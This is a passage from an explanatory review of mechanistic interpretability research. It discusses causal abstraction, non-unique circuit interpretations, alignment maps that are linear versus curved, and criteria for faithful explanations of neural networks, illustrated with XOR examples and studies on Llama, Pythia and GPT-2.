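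By contrast, Sutter and colleagues consider the feature faithful when they train the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement, where the subject's number determines the verb's. Singular subjects lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lie in the region where it produces plural verbs. Moving a singular subject to where the plural ones are makes the verb plural.

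The plot shows how a link works, but calling the link parasitic takes a further judgement. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as one that joins two causally independent directions, and they admit that independence is difficult to define in a large network. For gender and verb number, we can judge independence from English grammar. In addition, however, a carry ought to affect the tens digit, so the evidence that the link is parasitic has to come from the experiments. They also note that finding a parasite feature doesn't rule out a real carry variable, which the model could store in a non-linear form.

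### What removing the subspace can show

Sutter and colleagues also removed the two carry dimensions from layer 20 and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. They take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the carry dimensions for addition.

The small drop rules out the possibility that the model lost its only record of the carry. With random ones digits, 45 out of every 100 sums involve a carry, so a model with no record of it should get many of them wrong. But the model could have lost one record and used another, since language models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit are an example.

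A backup could also explain why a swap changes the answer while a removal doesn't. If the backup takes over only when the main record is missing, swapping a different value into the main record would still change the answer, but deleting it would do little harm. A parasite feature gives the same pair of results, so removal alone can't distinguish the two.

The plot of the two coordinates is more useful here. If the subspace held the main record of the carry, moving a sum without a carry to where sums with a carry naturally lie should add 10 to the answer. In Llama, the answer stayed the same. The intact model's backup should not have interfered, because the record was changed rather than missing, though this assumes that backups in Llama work like those in GPT-2. A removal test isn't possible for the gender algorithm, because the model never followed that algorithm and so has no performance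 to lose.

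## Whether a network has only one faithful interpretation

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if a network could have only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues quote such wording from six papers and ask whether it is justified. They borrow the term identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine it uniquely. For example, if we know only that a + b = 10, neither a nor b is identifiable. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

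Uniqueness can fail in three ways:

- Several algorithms fit the same network.
- One algorithm fits at several places in the network. If a value passes unchanged from one layer to the next, for example, either layer can stand for it.
- Several subnetworks reproduce the same behaviour, as when a network contains two copies of a circuit and either copy is enough.

Parasite features allow additional alignments because they let an algorithm match directions that the network never connects. But a network can have more than one faithful interpretation even without them.

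### Two algorithms for exclusive or

Exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers "true" if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers "true" if either is true.

Both algorithms fit the following network. Its first layer has three units: u is 1 if A or B is true, v is 1 if both are true, and w is a copy of A. The second layer computes p = w − v and q = u − w. The output is p + q, and anything above 0.5 means "true".

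| A, B | u (A or B) | v (A and B) | w (A) | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second layer, p is 1 exactly when A is true but B is not, and q is 1 exactly when B is true but A is not. If we copy either of them from another input, the output is above 0.5 whenever at least one of them is 1, as the second algorithm requires. In the first layer, w cancels out, because p + q = (w − v) + (u − w) = u − v. So whatever values of u and v we copy in, the output is above 0.5 only when u is 1 and v is 0, as the first algorithm requires. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%.

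Checking for states that no input produces doesn't favour either algorithm. Copying u from (0, 0) into (1, 0) produces one such state, with q = −1, and copying q from (0, 1) into (1, 0) produces another, with p and q both 1.

### Enumerating the interpretations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They distinguish two strategies for interpreting a network. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that could implement it, as in DAS.

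To judge an interpretation of a circuit, they use a commuting condition for each variable j of the algorithm:

τ_j(N(h)) = G_j(τ_parents(h))

h holds the activations that represent the variables used to compute j, and N is the network's computation from those activations to the neurons for j. G_j is the algorithm's rule for j, and the maps τ turn activations into the algorithm's values. The criterion for the what-then-where strategy is an IIA of 100% for every variable.

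They first trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. For where-then-what, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then went through each one layer by layer, listing every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. These subnetworks had 536 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. For what-then-where, they tried two algorithms on every subset of neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. In another XOR network of the same size, they tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted.

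Some of these interpretations differ less than the totals suggest. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and four of them differ only at the output neuron. In all four, neuron s in the previous layer is true when the inputs match, and neuron d in the same layer is true when they differ. The output gate can be "d", "not s", "d and not s" or "s implies d". These gates agree whenever exactly one of s and d is true, as it is for every real input. They disagree when s and d are equal, so setting s and d separately would show which gate describes the network. The where-then-what search doesn't include this test. The what-then-where search does use interventions, but it still found many perfect alignments.

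As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where, excluding networks with no valid interpretation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The where-then-what figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits and never let one gate span several neurons.

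Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. Spare capacity therefore seems to be one reason a network can have more than one interpretation, though this still happened in networks that computed six gates.

To test whether larger networks also have more than one valid circuit, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. However, the layers they searched were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

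### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for five Pythia models on a simple copying task. They used an algorithm that removes connections one at a time when doing so has little effect. Repeated searches found different circuits even when the input tokens were equally common. Still, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

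They conclude that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable subnetworks, so a difference between two circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference between the rules. The conclusion may not hold for every task, because *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

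Different circuits could also be correct for different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups the examples of a task by how the model seems to process them, then finds a circuit for each group. Circuits found on different variants of the same task sometimes shared few connections and worked poorly on each other's variants. In such cases each circuit covers its own part of the task, so they are not competing explanations.

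Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives within a group of 12 neurons, which has only 4,096 subsets. He asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. He then copied the 12 neurons' activations from the question about the main character into the two-step question. This usually switched the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba", while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

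Often the full group was unnecessary, and two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the answer. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model's original preference was weak, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "weak" after seeing some of the results.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 2 points and each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 0.5. Any five neurons then switch the answer, so many pairs of these subsets don't overlap, even if all 12 neurons do the same job. If the preference were 4 points, switching the answer would take nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine would overlap.

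### Compatible and rival interpretations

Two different interpretations can both be true of the same network at different levels of detail. For hierarchical equality, the algorithm that computes only B1 is the three-gate algorithm with B2 left out, so the three-gate algorithm refines it.

Méloux and colleagues set such cases aside. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition is broad enough to include descriptions that can both be true. In the XOR network above, one algorithm describes the first layer and the other describes the second, so they conflict only if we treat each as a complete account of how the network computes XOR. The readings 2x and x+1 conflict more directly, because they give the same unit different meanings.

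A pragmatic response to non-uniqueness is to count an explanation as good if it helps people predict or control the network, which several explanations can do. Méloux and colleagues apply this to the dispute over directions found by DAS. On this view, Wu and colleagues could defend those directions as useful for prediction and control, whether or not they describe the mechanism correctly. But two explanations can predict equally well in every case tested so far and differ in the next one, as the four output gates do when s equals d, so a pragmatist still needs to know where the explanations agree.

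Pluralists hold that a complex system needs several explanations, because people ask different questions about it and simplify it in different ways. This explains why a network can have several compatible interpretations, but not why it can have rival interpretations that answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues note that physics also has such rivals. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and evidence may likewise never single out one interpretation of a network.

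Others want stricter criteria. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Preferring shorter explanations has the same problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest following causal abstraction more fully, by accounting for every state of the network and giving a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience that tests an explanation in several independent ways. They haven't shown that either approach would leave only one interpretation, and the theorem on unrestricted maps implies that causal abstraction can't unless researchers also limit the map.

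### Whether two networks share an interpretation

If a network can have many interpretations, comparing two networks by one interpretation each may not show whether they work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead compares the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. In the paper, a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation fits it under some allowed map, and two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

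This definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Otherwise someone could describe both networks by an algorithm that has only an input and an output, and any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent.

Sun and Toneva's test, called Congruity, doesn't require anyone to know what the interpretations are. It works as follows:

1. Find components in each network that don't matter for the task, and change them to create variants of that network.
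2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network. "Close" means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other with little error.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons n times.

If s is the number of times a network's own variant is at least as close, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

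Networks that share an interpretation should be about as close to each other as to their own variants. The variant then wins about half of the 2n comparisons, and the score is near 1. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0. With ten rounds and 15 wins out of 20, the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

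On indirect object identification, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The six-algorithm test is better evidence because networks with the same algorithm had different sizes and weights.

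Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect similar activations to equivalent interpretations. If ε is the distance between the two interpretations, then

ε ≥ (d_repr − (δ1 + δ2 + Δ)) / (Lip(ρ1) + 1)

where d_repr is how far the two sets of activations are from being linearly equivalent. The terms δ1 and δ2 measure how imperfectly each network's activations correspond to its outputs, and Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ. Lip(ρ1) limits how quickly the activations can change when the underlying circuit changes. If d_repr is 1, the three error terms add up to 0.2 and Lip(ρ1) is 1, the interpretations must be at least 0.4 apart.

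An upper bound works in the other direction, but it grows with the variety of networks that implement each interpretation, so similar activations are weak evidence when an interpretation is very coarse. The bound also assumes that the activations capture everything that affects the distance between implementations.

### When a block of variables keeps its meaning

Interpretations can also differ in ways that don't matter. For example, two training runs might both store a concept in a block of several coordinates but arrange those coordinates differently. Some representation-learning methods guarantee only block identifiability, which means they recover each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it.

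Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider algorithms that are constructive abstractions of a representation, with a separate block for each variable. They prove that any invertible change inside the blocks, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, preserves every such abstraction, provided that the map from blocks to variables changes accordingly. Any other re-description of the representation breaks at least one of these abstractions.

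Their example of a harmful change starts with two binary variables, x1 and x2, each in its own block, and replaces them with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 writes a fixed value in the old description, but in the new one it copies y2 into y1, so the value written depends on the input. Recovering x1 also takes both new variables, so x1 no longer has its own block.

The equality circuit M*, which stores the final answer instead of B2, involves almost the same change. B2 is 1 when D1 equals D2, so it combines the two original variables. We therefore can't use the theorem to treat the two readings of M* as the same interpretation with different labels.

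The theorem assumes that the abstraction is exact and that researchers already know the blocks and what each one means. It covers only interventions that fix the values of whole blocks. Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small test on artificial data. They trained a reference network and ten others, and of those ten they kept the four that reconstructed the data well enough. They could transfer edits of a concept from the reference network to each of the four with little error.

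### Certifying agreement under intervention

Someone who wants to predict what a network will do may not need a unique interpretation if all the remaining candidates make the same predictions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a procedure for establishing this:

1. Collect every candidate that fits the observations.
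2. Find an allowed intervention, within a cost limit, on which two candidates disagree.
3. Run it on the real network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Stop when no allowed intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the original candidates included an accurate model of the network, every remaining candidate now matches the network on every allowed intervention within the limit. More observations can't replace the interventions when the candidates differ only on inputs that never occur.

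Khanzadeh and colleagues' test case uses images of three handwritten digits. If the pointer digit is below 5, it selects the left digit; otherwise, it selects the right one. The network has to determine whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, small digits are greenish and large ones are reddish, so a network can succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based answers 26% of the time.

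They then applied the procedure to 18 networks built to have one known unit for each digit. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, each of which changed a digit's colour or replaced the digit. For 96% of the images, the candidates included an accurate model of the network, and every certificate for those images was correct to within 0.05 in the output probability.

The assumption about the candidates matters most when nobody can check it. In three of the networks, the pointer took a separate route that bypassed its unit. Every candidate predicted that changing the unit would affect the answer, so the procedure had no disagreement to test and did not detect that the change had no effect. When the procedure could also change that unit and the cost limit was raised, 97% of its runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these. In a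 network that spreads its variables over many neurons, researchers would also have to find an alignment before they could use the procedure.

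## Which maps should count

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers allow every map, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. Researchers therefore have to exclude some maps, for reasons that don't depend on which algorithm they hoped to find.

### Linear maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, on the grounds that these match how networks use their own activations. Each layer starts by multiplying the activations it receives by its weights, so its units can recover a variable in one step if it is stored along a direction. If the variable were stored nonlinearly, later layers would have to decode it first. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists reason the same way when they use linear regression to compare brain recordings with computational models.

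They also list many studies that used linear maps to find variables in language models, including variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. The researchers assumed that a linear map would find the variable if it was there. Their success shows that networks encode many variables linearly, which is the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form is that networks encode everything this way.

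Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a counterexample to the strong form in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences without error.

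The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace and tested this with a version of DAS. They then tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the right sequence.

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
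| A subspace for each pair of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The hypothesis in the last row is that the network stores all the symbols along the same directions but at a different size for each position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Decimal numbers work similarly. We can store a 3 followed by a 7 as 3.7, and no rotation can separate the two digits because there is only one number to rotate. But we can still change either digit, by adding 2 to turn the 3 into a 5 or subtracting 0.3 to turn the 7 into a 4. The intervention in the last row changes a symbol in the same way, by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position.

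Control networks of the same small sizes solved the task without receiving their own earlier outputs as input, and DAS did find linear subspaces in them. A weakness in the search therefore probably doesn't explain why DAS failed on the original small networks.

The onion map can also have fewer parameters than a rotation. In a network with 128 units, a rotation has 8,128 free parameters. The onion map needs a vector of 128 numbers for each of the 30 symbols, or 3,840 in all, plus the parameters for the scale. With 48 units, the rotation has fewer parameters, 1,128 compared with at least 1,440 for the onion map. Restricting maps to linear ones is therefore not the same as restricting them to simple ones. Still, these networks are very small, and the larger ones did use linear subspaces once they had enough units to do so.

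A code can also look non-linear because researchers chose the wrong variable. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on games of the board game Othello and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code in the same kind of model by testing for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is Black's turn, or if neither is true. Colour is therefore an equality gate applied to ownership and turn, which no linear function of those two variables can compute.

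### Curved features

Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need more than one dimension. In their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence that models also use non-linear representations. They recommend more flexible maps where simple ones fail, even though their own experiments show that linear maps can already link unrelated features.

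Part of this disagreement is about what counts as linear. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the circle needs two dimensions. A rotation can still isolate those two dimensions, and an interchange intervention can copy both. The circle's shape matters only when someone moves the state to a point between two days.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages, and another through the model's output probabilities. They checked whether answers that were far apart in the activations were also far apart in the outputs.

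| Task | Correlation, measuring along the activation curve | Correlation, measuring in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations alone don't show that the model uses the curve, so the researchers moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order when the activations followed the curve. When they followed a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day.

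Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre at its midpoint, far from every day, but it starts and ends at the same states as the path around the circle. Ordinary interchange interventions copy only values from real runs, so they can succeed without showing whether those values lie on a curve or what the points between them mean.

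These shapes may be predictable before looking inside a model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry leads word-embedding models, which represent each word as a vector, to arrange the months in a circle. Their theory also predicts a curve for historical years and a linear code for the latitude and longitude of cities, and its predictions match the representations in large language models as well. A theory like this could give researchers a reason to choose a linear or curved map before seeing which one scores better, at least for concepts with such regular statistics.

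### Limits on complexity

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit how complicated they can be. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property for itself, in which case its accuracy says little about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several attempts to solve this problem:

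- Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, train the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word. If the probe does nearly as well on these, it could have memorised the real labels too.
- Description length, which Voita and Titov used in 2020, counts the bits needed to communicate the labels with the probe's help. A complicated probe adds to the total.
- Accuracy–complexity curves, from Pimentel and colleagues in the same year, show how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe, so nobody has to pick one level in advance.

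None of these ended the debate about probes, but all of them could apply to alignment maps, and researchers have already applied control tasks to them. Sutter and colleagues' test, which made a carry change Llama's answers by each amount from 1 to 9, follows the same logic.

An untrained network provides another baseline. If a map scores as high on a network with random weights as on a trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the network learned. This comparison is enough to discount the most complex maps for hierarchical equality, which reached over 80% on untrained networks. The baseline is less useful against false interpretations that depend on structure created by training, such as a direction that reliably controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Researchers also can't simply subtract the baseline from the score, because the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after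 training than before.

There is no agreed cutoff for how complex a map can be, and it is hard to see how to justify one. The ranking of maps by complexity depends on whether we count layers, parameters or bits. The definition of causal abstraction also gives no basis for deciding whether it is worse to miss a complicated code in the network or to accept a map that does the computation itself.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own measure of consistency. It reduces the risk of contrived maps by giving each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. But if the low-level variables are individual neurons, giving each high-level variable its own set would also exclude the rotations that trained networks usually need.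 The paper leaves to future work the question of which valid abstractions are simple enough to be good explanations.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a map by what it helps people predict instead of by its form. In their example, a child should be able to move from shapes and faces to arrows. This prediction holds only if two matching arrows produce the state that stands for "same". For a network, such a prediction is more likely to hold if the map picks out states that the network relies on.

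On this view, linear maps are preferable only to the extent that they lead to good predictions, and the best restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, or from task to task. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict what a network will do after further training, which depends on how it learns as well as on its current computation.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found with DAS help predict when a language model will be right. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including indirect object identification and the price-range question from the Alpaca study. They changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by replacing dollars with Turkish lira or translating the names. These changes lowered the model's accuracy,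 in one case from 98% to 71%.

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. To predict whether the model will answer a question about lira correctly, they copy the activations in the subspace for one of the algorithm's variables from that question into several dollar questions that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as they would under the algorithm, the subspace probably holds the right value for the lira question, so they predict a correct answer.

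They compared this with two methods that need no interpretation. One, model confidence, uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For model confidence, it shows the best version tested.

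| Task and inputs | Model confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, original | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, original | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Indirect object, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, original | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice, with distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

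The price task shows the difference most clearly. The probe was the best of the three on the original questions but little better than guessing after the currency changed, while counterfactual simulation lost much less. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no advantage on the original multiple-choice questions, which come from subjects as different as law and algebra. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little except their format, so the algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

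Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tended to give better predictions, but this relationship no longer held as the IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors, perhaps because the model computes those variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using predictive accuracy to choose between locations with a similar IIA.

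The study is good evidence that causal variables can be useful beyond the inputs used to find them. But it used only linear maps, so it doesn't show that linear maps predict better than non-linear ones. Its predictions also covered only whether an answer would be right, which is narrower than predicting what the model will say.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because the map may be wrong or the network may use the algorithm on familiar inputs and something else on new ones. For example, a network that fails on arrows could still represent sameness among shapes. Researchers therefore have to say which inputs an interpretation covers before a failure on new inputs can count against it.

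### Maps that survive a change in conditions

An abstraction can also depend on unstated background conditions. In the cholesterol example, suppose for simplicity that the risk of heart disease equals LDL minus HDL. If everyone in one population has twice as much LDL as HDL, their risk is one third of their total cholesterol. If everyone in another population has three times as much LDL as HDL, their risk is half of their total. A rule that predicts risk from total cholesterol can therefore be perfect in the first population and wrong in the second.

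Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, require an abstraction to hold across a range of such conditions. They look for the linear map T that keeps the worst case as small as possible:

min over T of [ max over ρ within ε of ρ̂ of the average error of T under ρ ]

Here the average is over interventions, ρ̂ is the observed distribution of background conditions, and ρ is any distribution within a distance ε of it. The distance measures how much one distribution has to move to become the other, as in optimal transport. When ε is 0, the map has to work only under the conditions in the data. As ε grows, the requirement approaches agreement under all conditions, which would be impossible to check with finite data.

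In a test on images of coloured digits with heavy noise, this method had an error of 215, compared with 22,201 for the version with ε set to 0 and 471 for the best competing method. On battery manufacturing data the gain was much smaller, with an error of 297 against 320, and both errors varied by around 150 between runs. In simulations with linear causal models, the ordinary method was slightly better when the test data had no added noise, so robustness can reduce accuracy somewhat under normal conditions.

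Felekis and colleagues assume that researchers already know the causal graphs and which interventions correspond, and they haven't tried the method on language models. All their maps are linear, so they require robustness in addition to linearity. The robustness requirement could help exclude maps that overfit one set of inputs, but only for the kinds of change that the chosen range includes.

### Representations that can be wrong

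Another way to limit maps is to require the matched parts of the network to represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Geiger and colleagues take their three criteria for this (information, use and possible misrepresentation, all described earlier) from 2023 work by their co-author Jacqueline Harding.

The criterion of use already excludes many properties that a probe can read, and it would also exclude the idle gender neuron from the work on parasite features. But researchers usually test for use by intervening, and intervening on a badly chosen coordinate can make an unused feature appear to control the output.

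The criterion of misrepresentation has a less obvious consequence. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality for four shapes, A to D, but the part that checks the first pair wrongly treats (C, D) as a match. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents C and D as the same, and that this is why it gives wrong answers for inputs that begin with that pair.

Suppose we alter the algorithm so that B1 is 1 if the first two shapes match or if they are (C, D). If all 16 possible first pairs are equally common, the original algorithm has an IIA of 15/16, or 94%, because swaps of its B1 fail only when the source begins with (C, D). The altered algorithm has an IIA of 100%, but under it the network never makes a mistake, because B1 is supposed to be 1 for (C, D).

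We can therefore say that the network misrepresents something only if we prefer the original algorithm, even though it fits less exactly. Choosing the interpretation with the highest IIA would always favour the altered algorithm. Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons to prefer the original. It is simpler and may predict more, and the network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

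This freedom is easy to abuse, since a researcher could dismiss any failed test as a mistake by the network. In the example, the network also gives wrong answers on inputs beginning with (C, D) without any intervention, which is some evidence that the network is at fault. If an interpretation failed only under intervention, there would be less reason to excuse it.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a system can't compute without representing something. But if a part gets its meaning from its role in an algorithm, as Geiger and colleagues think, we can't use that meaning to decide which algorithm the network runs. We would need an independent account of it. Geiger and colleagues think it sensible to follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea and accept a representation only if it is central to how a system generalises, at least when the aim is to predict how the system will handle new inputs.

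### Algorithms without matching parts

All these restrictions assume that a network running an algorithm has parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison denies this. He suspects that networks rarely have such parts, but unlike some philosophers and neuroscientists, he doesn't conclude that networks don't run algorithms. He instead defines a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks, as in the example of 2x+2 and 2(x+1) at the start.

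The definition uses no map between internal states and variables, so the theorem on unrestricted maps doesn't apply to it. The definition also distinguishes algorithms from memorised answers. A network that has memorised four outputs has to adjust each one separately, whether the new task is 4x+2 or 4x+4, so it should learn neither faster.

Learning speed can have other causes, though. On the inputs 1 to 4, the outputs of 2x+2 have to rise by 2, 4, 6 and 8 to match 4x+2, but by 4, 6, 8 and 10 to match 4x+4. A network might learn 4x+2 faster just because its outputs have to change less. This could explain the result for one of Morrison's two networks, but not for the other, which learned 4x+4 faster. Even for that network, he concludes only that it does not run 2x+2 and might run 2(x+1).

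Geiger and colleagues share Morrison's interest in what a network will learn next, but they want a definition of implementation that doesn't depend on learning. Learning speed also can't replace a map for every purpose. If a network learns 4x+4 quickly, we may have evidence that it runs 2(x+1), but we still don't know where it holds x+1 or how its output would change if we changed that value during a run.
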